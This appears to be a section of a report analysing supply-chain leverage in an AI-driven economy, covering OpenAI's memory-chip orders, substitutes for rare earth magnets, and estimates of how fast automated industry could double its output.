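Even the full $100 billion would buy only a small part of the world's industry. SK hynix alone earns that much operating profit in less than five months at its current rate. Buyout funds usually borrow as well, so the fund could buy more than it raised, but Bezos's power would depend more on which companies it bought than on how much it bought. Owning the only supplier of a component that every aircraft maker needs might give him a lot of power over those companies, and it might cost far less than a collection of ordinary parts makers that would give him little power over anyone.

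OpenAI, which owns no chip factory, developed its first AI processor, Jalapeño, with the American chip company Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures it. Having its own design makes OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but it still has to compete for TSMC's production lines and Korean memory chips.

### Ordinary scaling or an attempt to deny supply?

Burch argues that OpenAI's memory plans could be an attempt at exclusion. Treating the letters as a year's firm orders gives 10.8 million wafers, far more than Stargate seems to need. Correcting the slip in Burch's arithmetic makes the excess look even larger, because Stargate would need only 14% of those wafers. Burch suggests that OpenAI might want to keep memory scarce and expensive so that people can't run good AI models on their own computers and phones and have to keep paying for models in the cloud. In October 2026 Altman said it was "quite terrible"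 that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers.

Ordinary scaling could explain the figure of 900,000 wafers a month. Memory factories take so long to build that a company expecting its need for computing to multiply has to tell suppliers years ahead. Even without rivals, it might name a very high number to persuade them to expand. At Burch's ratios, that many wafers would equip about 72 gigawatts of data centres a year, seven times the whole Stargate plan. The figure therefore looks more like an ambition than a plan to buy the wafers, let alone hoard them secretly.

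The motive Burch suggests also has a weakness. If expensive memory did stop people from running AI at home, Google, Anthropic and every other company that sells AI through the cloud would benefit too, while OpenAI paid for the excess wafers. Altman's remark that data centres would make better use of the memory doesn't settle whether OpenAI had this motive, because someone who simply wanted more memory would also say that.

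Better evidence would come from what the buyer does with its purchases. A company that is scaling installs its chips as soon as it has power for them, whereas one trying to exclude rivals might leave them in a warehouse. The contracts are also evidence, since a clause that stops a supplier from selling to competitors is hard to explain as a way to get more memory. Investigators could also ask whether the purchase would have made commercial sense if it had not harmed rivals, and look for internal messages about the buyer's aims.

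On these tests, the memory case looks mostly like scaling. OpenAI is short of computing power, and in September 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it couldn't meet demand. Its letters were about expanding production, and SK Group has since pursued large deals with Anthropic and Microsoft. There is no public evidence of a clause that bars the Korean companies from supplying OpenAI's rivals, but the texts of the letters and most of the later contracts are private, so exclusive terms remain possible.

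So far the memory shortage has most hurt companies that don't compete with OpenAI. In June 2026 American trade associations for carmakers, telecoms companies, medical device makers and others asked the Trump administration to deal with it. OpenAI has little to gain from making car electronics more expensive. A new AI developer is in a worse position than a carmaker, because it needs far more memory and may not be able to pay large deposits or commit to five years of purchases. If a few rich companies reserve most of the world's supply, they could keep new AI developers out of the market for years without intending to.

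The same questions would apply to Bezos's fund if it started buying companies. If the factories it bought kept supplying other firms on the same terms as before, and Prometheus sold its software to competing manufacturers, the fund would look like an ordinary investment in automation. If it bought the sole supplier of some component and then stopped selling to rivals, that would be a textbook case of foreclosure.

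## Does advanced AI strengthen or weaken control over inputs?

The export controls and shortages of 2025 and 2026 happened while people still did most engineering and factory work. If AI did that work, demand for chips, power and robots would rise, and losing access to an input needed to produce them would do more damage. But AI could also help a buyer who had been cut off find a substitute or build a refinery sooner. Whether suppliers gain leverage depends on which effect is larger and which comes first.

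### What stays scarce when thinking is cheap

Suppose every bakery in a town could hire any number of bakers for free. Each would bake more bread until its ovens were full, and after that more bakers would be useless. The bakeries would then bid against one another for ovens, and oven owners would collect much of the gain. Economists call ovens and bakers complements, because each is worth more when there is more of the other.

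Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. Production in their model depends on many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, and the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. The formula that showed how much output falls when an input runs short also covers the opposite case. If an input becomes unlimited and the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, output rises to this multiple of its old level:

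*Y* = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP spent on the input. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP. At their elasticity of 0.3, making all cognitive work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.5, the gain would be 50%.

Incomes would shift much more than output. With perfect competition and an elasticity of 0.3, the formula implies that cognitive work would earn almost nothing because it would be unlimited, while the inputs that remained scarce would together earn almost 80% more than before. Some of that would go to the owners of the energy, land and materials used to produce AI, as *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) also argues.

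Economists disagree about what would stay scarce. Jones and Tonetti think it is human labour, in tasks such as rewiring an old building. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) considers what happens if machines can replace any worker. Factories can then make more machines but not more ore, so in the long run all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources.

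In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) expects the income to go to computing power instead. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. An economy can't keep growing unless its bottleneck work expands or becomes extremely valuable, but it can grow with a fixed amount of supplementary work. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, output grows in step with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo also expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

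Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that scarce materials such as rare earths may limit growth however capable AI becomes, because extra work can't readily produce more of them. They also object that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. That growth depends on ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, so Restrepo's model leaves out the chokepoints that matter here.

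The model still helps identify when those chokepoints matter most. In one of Restrepo's scenarios, capable AI exists but there aren't enough chips to use it everywhere, so it takes over work gradually. In another, chips are plentiful and each advance in algorithms immediately automates more work. Suppliers of chips and memory would have much more leverage in the first scenario, and the memory shortage of 2026 suggests that AI companies are closer to it.

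Advanced AI might not make owners of scarce inputs richer. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), a theoretical paper without real-world data, shows that the result depends on how much more people buy when AI makes goods cheap. Suppose an economy has 100 units of general resources and uses 60 to make automated goods. Spending on land equals the resources left for other uses, so it starts at 40. If AI halves the resources needed for each good and people buy no more goods than before, the goods take only 30 units and spending on land rises to 70. If people buy three times as much, the goods take 90 units and spending on land falls to 10.

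Song also shows that an input can lose its value even when its supply is fixed. If better technology lets chipmakers do more with each gram of a metal, and demand for chips doesn't grow, the metal becomes less and less valuable. If every chip needs a full gram whatever the technology, and there isn't enough metal to meet demand, the metal can stay valuable indefinitely.

Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites research by Trammell and Patel suggesting that this share has been fairly flat historically and may take a long time to rise much. This is evidence against mine owners soon becoming rich enough to rule. But income share is a poor guide to leverage, because the inputs whose loss would do the most damage are often cheap. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) notes that damaging one weak link can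 be very costly. Jones is referring to hackers, but an export ban can do the same kind of harm.

### Substitutes, redesigns and new deposits

Korinek and Stiglitz also analyse the opposite case, in which AI lets producers use fewer natural resources. Suppose resource owners earn 5% of a world output of 1,000, or 50. AI then helps producers replace some resources with skilled labour, so the owners' share falls to 4% while output grows to 1,100, and they earn 44. To break even, they would have needed output to grow by 25%, which happens in the model only when resources are already extremely scarce. A country that depends on resource exports could therefore become poorer while the world gets richer. Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from rare earth exporters.

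How close AI is to replacing a strategic material depends on whether researchers have only predicted a substitute, synthesised it, or mass-produced it. A predicted material exists only in a calculation, and a synthesised one may exist only as a small laboratory sample. To keep a car plant running, a substitute must be mass-produced, which means that factories make it by the tonne at a price and quality that customers accept.

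AI has made predicting new materials very fast. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals.

In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties. They used it to propose strongly magnetic compounds made from elements with low supply risk, which is close to what buyers of rare earth magnets would want. Those compounds were only predictions. The team's partners synthesised a different material, a tantalum chromium oxide chosen for its resistance to compression. That resistance measured 169 gigapascals against a target of 200, and a critic later argued that chemists already knew of the compound.

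Later in 2025, researchers at the University of New Hampshire used AI to build a database of 67,573 magnetic materials and identified 25 compounds not previously known to stay magnetic at high temperatures. A motor magnet must also keep its magnetism when exposed to opposing magnetic fields. This depends on both the compound and the size and arrangement of tiny grains inside the magnet, which depend on how a factory makes it.

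Iron nitride shows how long the later stages can take. Researchers in Japan reported its unusually strong magnetism in 1972, and it contains only iron and nitrogen. But it breaks down at the temperatures used to bake ordinary magnets, so existing plants couldn't simply switch to it. The American company Niron Magnetics broke ground on a factory in Minnesota in September 2025 and plans to make 1,500 tonnes a year from 2027. The IEA expects buyers outside China to need 60,000 tonnes of rare earths for magnets in 2035. Rare earths make up roughly 30% of a strong magnet's weight, so that is enough for about 200,000 tonnes of magnets. Niron's factory would make less than 1% of that amount.

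Redesigned products are much further along, and they didn't need advanced AI. Since 2020, BMW has mass-produced electric cars whose motors use current in copper windings instead of permanent magnets. In 2016, Honda launched a hybrid car whose motor magnets contain no dysprosium or terbium. Motors without permanent magnets tend to be bulkier, which matters less in a car than in a robot's wrist.

AI might help most with redesign. Changing a motor means checking how the change affects the gearbox, the cooling and everything around it, and much of that is cognitive work. AI could also check who controls the ingredients of each possible substitute. Magnet makers who ran such a check might have avoided relying on holmium before China restricted it too.

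Refining is harder. AI could simulate the hundreds of separation stages and choose which experiments to run, but it would still need the data on real ores that engineers outside China lack. Even with better AI, those engineers might need several years of trials.

Mineral exploration has made some progress, though this does little about refining. The American company KoBold Metals uses AI to decide where to drill. Its best-known project is Mingomba, a large and unusually rich copper deposit in Zambia. Earlier owners knew of the deposit, but KoBold's work measured its size more accurately. The company hopes to start mining there in the early 2030s.

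### Loss multiplied by delay

A simple approximation combines the two effects:

leverage ≈ loss per month × months until replacement

Suppose that losing an input costs a country 10 a month and that replacing it takes 36 months. Advanced AI raises the loss to 40 a month, because the country now needs the input for robots and data centres, but it also shortens the time needed to replace the input.

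| | Loss per month | Months until replacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 10 | 36 | 360 |
| AI shortens the wait a lot | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| AI shortens the wait less | 40 | 18 | 720 |

Because the loss has quadrupled, the supplier's leverage falls only if the wait drops below a quarter of its old length, or under nine months. If AI just halves the wait, leverage doubles.

The result counts only the buyer's total loss from a cut-off. In the bargain described earlier, the supplier would also lose sales and might face retaliation. The approximation also assumes that the buyer has no reserves. A six-month stockpile would remove all of the supplier's leverage in the second row of the table, but would reduce it only from 720 to 480 in the third.

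Economic growth during the cut-off increases the total loss, especially if the wait is long. If the monthly loss starts at 40 and doubles every year along with the economy, it totals about 290 over six months and about 1,270 over 18 months. If it stayed at 40, the totals would be 240 and 720.

Suppliers are likely to gain leverage first, because demand can rise much faster than buyers can build replacements, as it did for memory chips in 2026.

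Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects similar competition for resources across heavy industry once AI can do human cognitive work. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. A country trying to build its own refinery would need the same machinery and workers, so an AI boom could at first delay the refinery as well as raise the country's losses.

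### Which delays AI can shorten

Suppose the original 36 months consist of 12 for search and design, 6 for permits, 12 for construction and 6 for qualification, in which customers test the new part before they rely on it. AI that makes search and design ten times faster cuts the total to about 25 months, and even instant search and design would leave 24. At 25 months and a loss of 40 a month, leverage is about 1,000, almost three times what it was before advanced AI.

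AI can probably shorten search, design and planning the most. It can compare thousands of compounds, design a plant and work out a schedule that keeps crews from waiting for one another. It can also work on several designs in parallel, so one failure causes less delay.

Construction faces more physical limits. Robots could work through the night, but concrete needs time to harden and specialised machines may take a year or more to arrive. This delay could shrink a lot once robots can build such machines, though someone must first build those robots.

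Permit delays are mostly political. AI could write an application in a day, but the law may still give neighbours months to object. Governments can move faster when they want to. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany built its first import terminal for liquefied gas, at Wilhelmshaven, in about 200 days, helped by a law that sped up approvals. The terminal used a specialised ship that already existed, so it was much easier to build than a new rare earth refinery.

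Qualification may be the hardest step to speed up. Engineers can make a magnet age faster by heating it above its normal operating temperature, and AI can predict where it will fail. But a carmaker that installs bad magnets in a million cars faces a huge recall, so it will want evidence from real use. In an emergency, a government might accept a less tested part in a single-use drone, but probably not in a passenger aircraft.

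A buyer can do some of this before anyone cuts it off. With cheap AI engineers, a company could design and test substitutes for hundreds of inputs. Even if it never used most of them, they would lower its suppliers' prices, as in the bargaining example. But this works only if the buyer could produce the substitute soon after a cut-off, so a crystal that has only been predicted would not be enough.

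### Why delay costs more in a race

If an economy grows by 3% a year, losing six months of growth leaves it about 1.5% behind a rival that kept growing. If output doubles every year, the same delay leaves the rival about 1.4 times as large (2^0.5). The rival keeps that advantage as long as both grow at the same rate. Binder similarly points out that a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

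Even a partial or brief cut-off can matter. Halving the growth rate for six months would leave the rival about 20% larger. A complete halt of one month would leave the rival 6% larger, so a supplier could do serious harm by processing export licences slowly.

Whether an economy could double every year depends on how fast automated industry can grow. If it could, the approximation above would understate leverage, because it counts only the output lost before replacement and ignores the lasting gap in size.

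The race also changes what a supplier wants. A mining company that refuses to sell loses money and usually hopes to resume sales soon, but a state that refuses to supply its main rival improves its position relative to that rival. This gives the state a better outside option than the supplier had in the bargaining example, where refusing to sell brought no such gain. The state may prefer the cut-off to any payment the rival could offer, in which case no deal is possible.

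### Whether the leading AI developer gains both ways

The country or company with the best AI might use it to find inputs its rivals can't replace, and to design alternatives to the inputs it depends on others for. A capable AI with access to customs records, patents and parts lists might find dependencies that don't show up in broad trade statistics, such as a rival's whole drone industry relying on one bearing factory.

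Suppose two countries each have leverage of 360 over the other by the approximation above. If the AI leader cuts its replacement time from 36 months to 12, the rival's leverage falls to 120 while the leader's stays at 360.

An AI company that finds a rival depends on a single bearing factory would still have to buy the factory or get a government to ban exports to control that supply. The rival can also search for its own weaknesses, and it has better data because it knows its own stocks and suppliers. If its AI is a few months behind, it may find the bearing problem a few months late. That delay could still matter, since building a second factory would take longer than the lag.

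Better analysis could also remove leverage that rests on fear, as Russia's leverage over Germany partly did in 2022. An AI that predicted how firms would adapt might have shown that Germany could manage without Russian gas. That would have reduced Russia's leverage only if ministers trusted the prediction more than they trusted the chemical industry.

New substitutes are hard to keep exclusive. If an American company invented and sold a good magnet made without rare earths, Chinese engineers could analyse a sample, and European carmakers could buy it. China would lose leverage over all magnet users, but the United States would gain leverage over the others only if it alone could make the magnet.

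The country with the best AI also needs to build what its AI designs. In the 36-month example, it might finish the design in one month but still need 24 months for the rest, for a total of 25. A rival with older AI might spend three months on the design but build the plant in six months instead of 12, and finish in 21 months. China's experience in refining and manufacturing could give it this kind of advantage even if American models stay ahead.

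AI might weaken American leverage over chipmaking sooner than Chinese leverage over refined minerals and magnets. China already has many of the factories it needs, and its main difficulty in chipmaking is learning to build lithography machines as precise as ASML's. Much of that problem is design and know-how, although the mirrors and light sources are also extremely hard to make. A Chinese model several months behind the best American one could still be good enough to help. The United States needs new refineries and magnet plants, which AI can do less to speed up.

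## How fast automated factories could build more factories

A new refinery takes years to build, partly because workers and construction machinery are limited. If robots did the construction, they could also build more robots and machinery, which might shorten the time needed to build the next refinery.

Today a company that doubles its factories also has to find more workers. According to Binder, this is why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Once machines can do the work, an economy can put far more of its output into new factories without waiting for new workers to grow up and train. This could lead to an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth in physical production.

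### Three stages and two rough estimates

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through a phone camera and giving advice. They guess that this could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Workers would be twice as productive, firms would be three times as well run, and office workers who lost their jobs would double the manual workforce. The threefold figure for firms looks too high. In a later analysis, Binder assumes that AI management could close only about a third of the productivity gap between factories, because much of the rest comes from location, pricing and measurement errors.

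In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human physical labor. A set of factories could together make everything in the set, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of such machines might double in days or weeks. They base this on an analogy with living things rather than an engineering estimate. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

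They also estimate in two ways how fast robots could double at the start of the second stage. American manufacturers add value each year worth about half of their physical capital, so if all of that value went into new capital, their capital would double in about two years. Better decisions by AI might cut that to a year or less.

The other estimate assumes a humanoid robot costs $100,000. If it works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, it does about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots also means building factories for them, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also do the design and management cheaply. They trust this method less than the first, and elsewhere in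 the note they put the doubling time at "a few years".

Robots could also multiply faster than their own earnings could pay for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outside investors would rush to fund anything with such high returns, so the limit would be how fast anyone could build robots. Estimating that limit requires looking at what robots and factories are made of, and what their parts are made of in turn.

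### The maximum growth rate

The maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Suppose an economy has only one product, a machine that makes more machines. Each machine builds 0.7 new ones a year, and 0.1 of each machine wears out. The growth rate is:

*g* = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year

After *t* years the economy has e^(0.6*t*) times as many machines as it started with, so the stock of machines doubles every (ln 2)/0.6 ≈ 1.2 years. The stock grows by 82% in the first year, rather than 60%, because new machines start building more machines immediately.

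The machines multiply only if they build new ones faster than existing ones wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) expresses this condition as the ratio of the build rate to the wear-out rate, which here is 0.7/0.1 = 7. The stock of machines grows if the ratio is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

A real economy needs many products in the right proportions. Suppose 500 machines build machines and 500 make steel. Each machine-builder can build 1.4 machines a year, and each steelmaker can make enough steel for 1.4, so the 1,000 machines produce 700 new ones a year. If 900 built machines and only 100 made steel, there would be enough steel for 140 new machines, and most of the machine-builders would be idle.

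Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does this calculation for the American economy. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses the 2017 tables for 398 industries, along with data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. For an economy that reinvests everything, the condition is:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

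Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need in order to grow at rate *g*. The maximum growth rate is the one *g* at which all industries can grow at the same rate.

Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds the costs and delays that slow growth. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

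| | Plants used as today | Full use of existing shifts | Round-the-clock shifts | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Paying for robots and computing | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Doubling the capital that mining and fossil fuels need | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

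The cost of robots and computing has surprisingly little effect on how fast the economy could double. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees and that a $425,000 share of a data centre does the cognitive work of more than a hundred. The second figure is very uncertain, because estimates of the computing needed for human-level thinking span a factor of 10,000. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's rate of plant use would rise only from 15 months to about 25.

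The delays in the table are one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The average delay between using materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders use materials throughout construction, including just before the factory opens.

Consumption affects growth the most, and it can't be estimated from engineering data. The last row assumes that people consume enough to cut growth by 40–50%. A government preparing for war might allow much less consumption.

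The result is not specific to the United States. Less detailed data for 18 rich countries give an average doubling time of 1.3 years, assuming free labour and leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose figures look unreliable. Germany has the longest doubling time, at 1.8 years. Binder could not find reliable data for China but, in a discussion under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour relative to machinery.

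These figures are based on today's production methods, which companies chose when workers were expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows those methods to change. An automated economy needs no offices or driver's cabs, and it can use cheap machines that wear out quickly, because the economy grows so fast that a machine built today would soon be a tiny part of it. It could also return to some older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used far more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel. That would be an advantage once robots do the work. Together these changes would reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months.

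At such speeds, construction delays become the main obstacle. If capital would grow at rate *r* per year without delays but takes *τ* years to start working, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *r*e^(−*gτ*). With a six-month delay, doubling *r* from 0.6 to 1.2 raises *g* only from 0.47 to 0.80.

Binder's results agree well with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both that method and Binder's main calculation rely on American data about how much capital industry needs.

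### What would be scarce in the first years

Today's economy is badly suited to rapid growth because it produces too little machinery, metal and construction. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be about 17% in an economy growing at the maximum rate. Basic metals would have to rise from 0.6% to about 7%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%.

A bad starting mix of machines slows growth. If the economy with 900 machine-builders and 100 steelmakers sends every new machine to the steelworks, it takes about 19 months to reach an even split, and by then it has 1,540 machines. With an even split from the start, it would have 2,560 by the same time. Until the two are in balance, another steelmaker adds 1.4 new machines a year, while another machine-builder adds none.

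The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition for 71 American industries, holding consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double in months. Electricity and other utilities take longest. Ignoring construction delays, they double in 4.3 years if plants run as much as they do today, and in 2.4 years if every plant runs round the clock. Utilities are slow because they are already a large part of the economy, so redirecting other production towards them helps less, and because power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output. With realistic delays and some growth in consumption, the first doubling takes about four to five years and the second about two more.

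Spare machine-tool and metal capacity would therefore be most valuable in the first year or so, when it is scarce and the whole build-out needs it. Power generation would stay valuable for longer, so an owner of idle power stations, or of factories that make generators and transformers, could have a good bargaining position for several years. A robot factory might be less valuable than it sounds, because in the model, factories build tens of millions of robots within a few years and robot supply doesn't seriously limit the build-out.

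Production capacity would be a more useful advantage than money at this stage. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that produce machinery and materials can't use the extra money. Scrapping shops and offices for parts saves a few months at most. In a simpler version of the model, the whole economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into an automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

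These are the fastest paths available to a planner who knows exactly what every industry will need. Real investors would expand production more slowly because they would build some of the wrong factories.

### Minerals and fuels

Growth on this scale would use up the best deposits. Binder estimates how much more mining equipment and other capital each tonne of metal would require if the economy were two, five or ten times its current size, without better technology or substitutes. In the table, 2.0 means twice as much capital per tonne, or per barrel for oil.

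| | Economy 2× today's | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Platinum-group metals | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Oil | about 2 | not enough oil | not enough oil |

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would mean mining about that much more. The average copper content of ore has fallen from 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would probably switch much of their wiring to aluminium well before ore grades fell that low, though this would require thicker cables and larger motors.

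Rare earth ore is plentiful, but dysprosium is costly because it makes up a very small part of the ore. A mine that sells all the dysprosium it can produce also digs up far more of the other rare earths than anyone wants. Binder expects a fully automated economy to mine 50 to 100 times as much rare earth, by mass, as the dysprosium it needs, and to store or throw away the rest. Platinum-group metals come mainly from three deposits, in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. The world produces only seven or eight tonnes a year of iridium, a platinum-group metal that some equipment for making hydrogen requires.

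Under current production methods, oil is the main limit on growth. The world has extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels and can recover roughly another 1.5 trillion. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that reaching five times today's size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. When a commenter objected that companies can already make oil from coal or gas, Binder agreed that plenty of substitutes exist and said the limit applies only to today's methods.

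If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc required ten times as much capital, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. The same increase for oil and gas would cut it to 0.41. An economy powered by solar with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, would grow at 0.45, and one powered by nuclear would grow at 0.50. The solar figure is probably too high, since Binder accepts that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply.

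Better technology could relax the energy limit. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar power system made of very thin, short-lived panels and finds that it could double in ten days to a month. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Building about 100 terawatts of it, a few doublings above current world power use, would use up today's reserves of iodine and caesium, though seawater contains much more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Relaxing the energy limit could therefore create a shortage of caesium, a metal that few people now consider strategic.

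### A costly input and a withheld one

Higher mining costs have little effect in the model because mining is only about 1% of output. The model also assumes that the growing economy can get any input if it spends enough. But a government that controls an input may refuse to sell at any price, so control of a mineral could still matter.

In the example of 1,000 machines that build 700 more a year, suppose that 1% of the cost of each new machine goes to a metal that has no substitute.

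- If the metal's price rises tenfold, each machine costs about 9% more. Growth falls from 0.60 to 0.54, and the economy doubles in 15 months instead of 14.
- If the supplier stops all sales, the economy builds no new machines and the old ones wear out by 10% a year.
- If the supplier keeps selling but never increases its shipments, the economy can build only 700 machines a year however large it becomes. After five years it has about 3,400 machines, compared with 20,000 if the supply had kept up. It can never exceed 7,000, because by then all the new machines go to replacing old ones.

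The third case may be the most important, because a supplier in an economy that doubles every year can do serious damage just by failing to expand. In a slow-growing economy, it would have to cut shipments, which everyone would see. A supplier that fails to expand could blame geology or slow permits, and its customers would find it hard to prove otherwise.

Assuming fixed proportions exaggerates the harm over five years, since buyers would look for substitutes and open their own mines. But some substitutes are poor. Ceramic ferrite magnets, which are made without rare earths, store about a tenth of the magnetic energy of the best rare earth magnets, so engineers would have to redesign many motors to use them.

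Binder's equation assumes that inputs are used in fixed proportions, so the maximum growth rate would be zero if any essential item in the tables were unavailable. The result looks robust to shortages only because every item is available and the categories are broad. For example, the tables group many metals together and don't list dysprosium separately.

The transition model also assumes that existing imports continue while the United States makes everything extra at home. This treats the country as able to expand every industry it relies on, but the United States has few refineries for rare earths and no company that makes EUV lithography machines. For a country in that position, the model estimates how fast it could grow after building the missing industries, or while others keep supplying it. The owner of a missing industry has the most leverage in the years before the country builds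 its own.

### How sound are the premises?

Full automation is the biggest assumption. In an industrial explosion, growth depends only on mining, manufacturing, construction and energy, so services such as medicine and childcare would not need to be automated. Binder also argues that leaving a few tasks to humans would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

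Workers released by automation could easily move to a remaining task like carrying boxes, but very few could repair lithography machines. Jones and Tonetti expect such hard-to-automate tasks, which they call weak links, to restrain growth. They calculate that if Americans had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, US private businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth through 2023. Better machines for tasks already automated would have added little. So even very capable AI might raise output slowly until it could do the last essential tasks, and quickly after that.

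Input-output tables can't show which tasks those are. They record how much an industry pays its workers, and Binder replaces that labour with robots and computing in proportion to its cost. A refinery might depend on a technician who can tell from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail, even if that technician earns only a thousandth of the refinery's total wages.

Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and have never written it down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices acquire skills from experts. In the model, long-run growth stops if automation leaves each expert needing one novice or fewer. Robots could avoid this problem, because once one robot has learned a skill, the others can copy it. But the first robot still has to learn the skill, perhaps from experts who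 work for a rival country's magnet makers.

Cheap skilled labour would make it easier to build specialised machines. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* gives the example of MRI scanners, which are expensive largely because skilled people make them in small numbers. If AI supplied the skill, the price could fall sharply. The argument seems strong for cost but weaker for time, since a chip factory may need many rounds of trial production before most of its chips work.

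The calculation is most likely to fail on chips. In the discussion of the first part, a commenter suggested that chipmaking could become the bottleneck, perhaps only after several doublings. Binder was sceptical because chip factories are such a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but accepted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. The fourth part also acknowledges that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, could limit growth more than energy does. The memory shortage of 2026 is a reason to take this seriously, because output rose only slightly even though customers offered far higher prices.

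Permits could add years, but the third part assumes that regulation takes no time. It also leaves out order backlogs, such as the wait of several years for some gas turbines and transformers. Omitting backlogs is reasonable when calculating long-run growth, because the wait depends on how many customers are in the queue and not just on how long a turbine takes to make. In the first years, though, new buyers would have to wait, and whoever was at the front of the queue would have a large advantage.

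Binder replies that regulation and slow adoption would only postpone the explosion, because some country would allow it and become much richer. Even a delay of a few years could decide which country leads, though it may be small compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be capable enough. With a one-year construction delay and 30% of output reinvested, Binder's most cautious assumptions about construction and saving, utilities would take nearly seven years to double.

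Many economists expect much slower growth. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that such forecasts assume AI stays at roughly its 2023 level, which amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. The two sides also measure different things. If there were ten times as many machines and each sold for a tenth of the price, total spending on them would stay the same, and GDP at current prices might barely change.

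Economic theory doesn't rule out explosive growth. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data that lets firms automate more tasks. If firms also keep investing in new capital, output becomes infinite within a finite time. Infinite output is impossible, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows how strong the feedback becomes without physical limits.

A lack of buyers might not limit growth at first. According to Binder, bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings. After that, much of the demand might have to come from governments in an arms race, and they could always want more than their rivals had.

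## Could one country or company outgrow all the others?

If automated industry can double its output every year or two, the country or company that starts first might end up producing more than everyone else combined. A leader that large could probably build the refineries, chip plants and magnet factories it lacked, so its rivals would eventually have little left to withhold from it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other strengths that would let an actor achieve "complete world domination". Military force is the obvious way to achieve it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could instead outgrow the rest without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

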